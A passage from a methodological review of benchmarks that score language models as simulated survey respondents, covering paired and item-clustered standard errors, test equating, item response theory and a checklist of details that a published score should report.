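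Suh and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can also improve models without making them larger. In *OdysSim*, the 8-billion-parameter model likewise had the highest overall score on the index.

A larger model can predict better than a smaller one without solving the problem. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Llama-3.3-70B predicted individuals' answers about 7 points better than Llama-3.1-8B on both surveys when it gave single answers, but it still didn't beat the demographic lookup.

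A more direct test would run several sizes of one current model family on the same questions, asking for both single answers and percentages. *When Synthetic Users Fail* comes close with its two Llama models, but 57% of the smaller model's percentage replies on the US survey were invalid, so that part of the comparison is unreliable.

### Putting scores on a common scale

The safest way to compare two models is to score both on the same items with the same measure. If you have their predictions for each item, you can do this without running either model again. For three of its four datasets, for example, *Item-Mean Surrogates* scored predictions that other teams had released, using a new measure and a new baseline. For the fourth, it generated the predictions from a released model.

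The main limit is that two benchmarks may have few items in common. If two teams each drew 500 of OpinionQA's 1,498 items at random, they would share about 167. If one team drew only 100, they would share about 33. The shared items may also be unusual, for example because both teams preferred contentious questions.

When two models have answered the same items, the tester should calculate the difference between their scores on each item and average those differences. Like a paired bootstrap, this removes most of the variation due to item difficulty. Hu and colleagues instead used a test that treats the two sets of scores as independent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 1.3 points higher without extra reasoning than with it, and the standard error of that difference is about 0.6 points under their method. If the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the paired difference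 would be about 0.27 points.

The tester also has to allow for answers to the same item being related. If a model misunderstands one question, it will probably be wrong about many people or groups at once. To allow for this, average the difference between the models within each item to get $d_i$, then calculate the standard error from the $J$ items:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{J}(d_i - \bar d)^2}{J(J-1)}}$$

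Accounting for variation between questions can change the conclusion of a comparison between models. Suppose two models each predict 100 people's answers to each of ten questions, and for 20% of the answers, one model is right and the other is wrong. Treating all 1,000 answers as independent gives a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points for the difference in accuracy. If the true difference between the models also varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 8 points, the standard error is about 2.9 points.

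*When Synthetic Users Fail* calculated its intervals by resampling individual answers and, as a check, resampled respondents. The results hardly changed, because only 7.6% of the US respondents and 1.8% of the others answered more than one question. Neither method resamples questions, so the intervals show only how the results might change if different people answered the same ten or 16 questions. They would probably be wider if they also reflected how results might change with different questions.

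If two benchmarks have no items in common, you can compare each model's margin over the same type of baseline. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy differs by 31 points between the US survey and the World Values Survey. Its margin over a demographic lookup differs by only 11 points, because its percentages tie with the lookup on the US survey and score 11 points below it on the World Values Survey. But a lookup built from more respondents, or from attributes such as country that predict answers well, is harder to beat, so the comparison is fair only if the two baselines use similar information.

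Exam boards face a similar problem when they compare students who took different versions of a test. They use *test equating*, which links the versions through shared questions or students. For benchmarks, the shared "students" would be models tested on both. If several models average 0.04 more error on benchmark Y than on benchmark X, you could add 0.04 to another model's error on X to estimate its error on Y.

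This works only if every model's error is higher on Y by about the same amount. In SimBench, the changes differ even in direction. Moving from SimBenchPop to SimBenchGrouped lowers the error of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct by 0.030 and that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 0.014, but raises that of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by 0.023. A tester who used one of these models as the link could adjust another model's score in the wrong direction. Using many models gives a better average correction, but that correction can still be wrong for a particular model.

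*Item response theory*, another method from educational testing, estimates the difficulty of each item and the ability of each model together. In its simplest form, the chance that model $m$ gets item $i$ right is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_m - b_i)}}$$

where $\theta_m$ is the model's ability and $b_i$ is the item's difficulty. A model with a 70% chance on one item has a 46% chance on an item that is one unit harder. Once enough models have answered overlapping sets of items, you can estimate a model's ability from any of the sets. More complicated versions allow for guessing, which matters when items have different numbers of options, and for continuous scores such as distances.

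The simple version assumes that one number describes a model's ability, but a single number can't show that base models do relatively well on divided questions and instruction-tuned models do relatively well on consensus questions. A model could also be good at policy questions and poor at everything else. Testers can estimate several abilities, but they need results from many different models, and ten versions of Llama provide less information than ten unrelated models. An item's difficulty can also fall over time if its survey results get into newer models' training data.

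Releasing results for each item makes all these methods possible, because other researchers can then find the shared items, group them by consensus or subject, and apply a different measure. The release should include the model's predictions along with the scores, since a score alone can't be converted to another measure. Publishing the human percentages can cause leakage, however, and some surveys' licences don't allow it. The tester can then release question identifiers and predictions, and let people with access to the survey calculate the scores.

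### What a published score must state

*When Synthetic Users Fail* has a useful checklist for simulated respondents. It asks researchers to report individual-level and group-level accuracy separately, compare the model with baselines, and give the rate of invalid replies. Comparing results across benchmarks requires more detail about the items and the calculation. A published score should state:

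- which items it covers, with their identifiers, how the researchers chose them and any changes to the wording
- whether the task is to predict individuals or groups, which attributes define the groups, and how many people each group contains
- when people answered the survey, whether the human figures use weights, and how the researchers treated "don't know" and refusals
- the exact version of the model, its training cutoff, the date of the test and whether the model could search the web
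- the full prompt, the elicitation method, the option orders, the number of samples and the treatment of invalid replies
- the formula for the measure, including the length of the scale, and how much weight each item and dataset gets in the average
- what a uniform guess, the question marginal and a demographic baseline score on the same items, and the highest score that sampling noise or retest consistency allows
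- the uncertainty in the score and in differences between models, with errors clustered by item
- separate results by subject, number of options and degree of consensus, and a file with the predictions for each item
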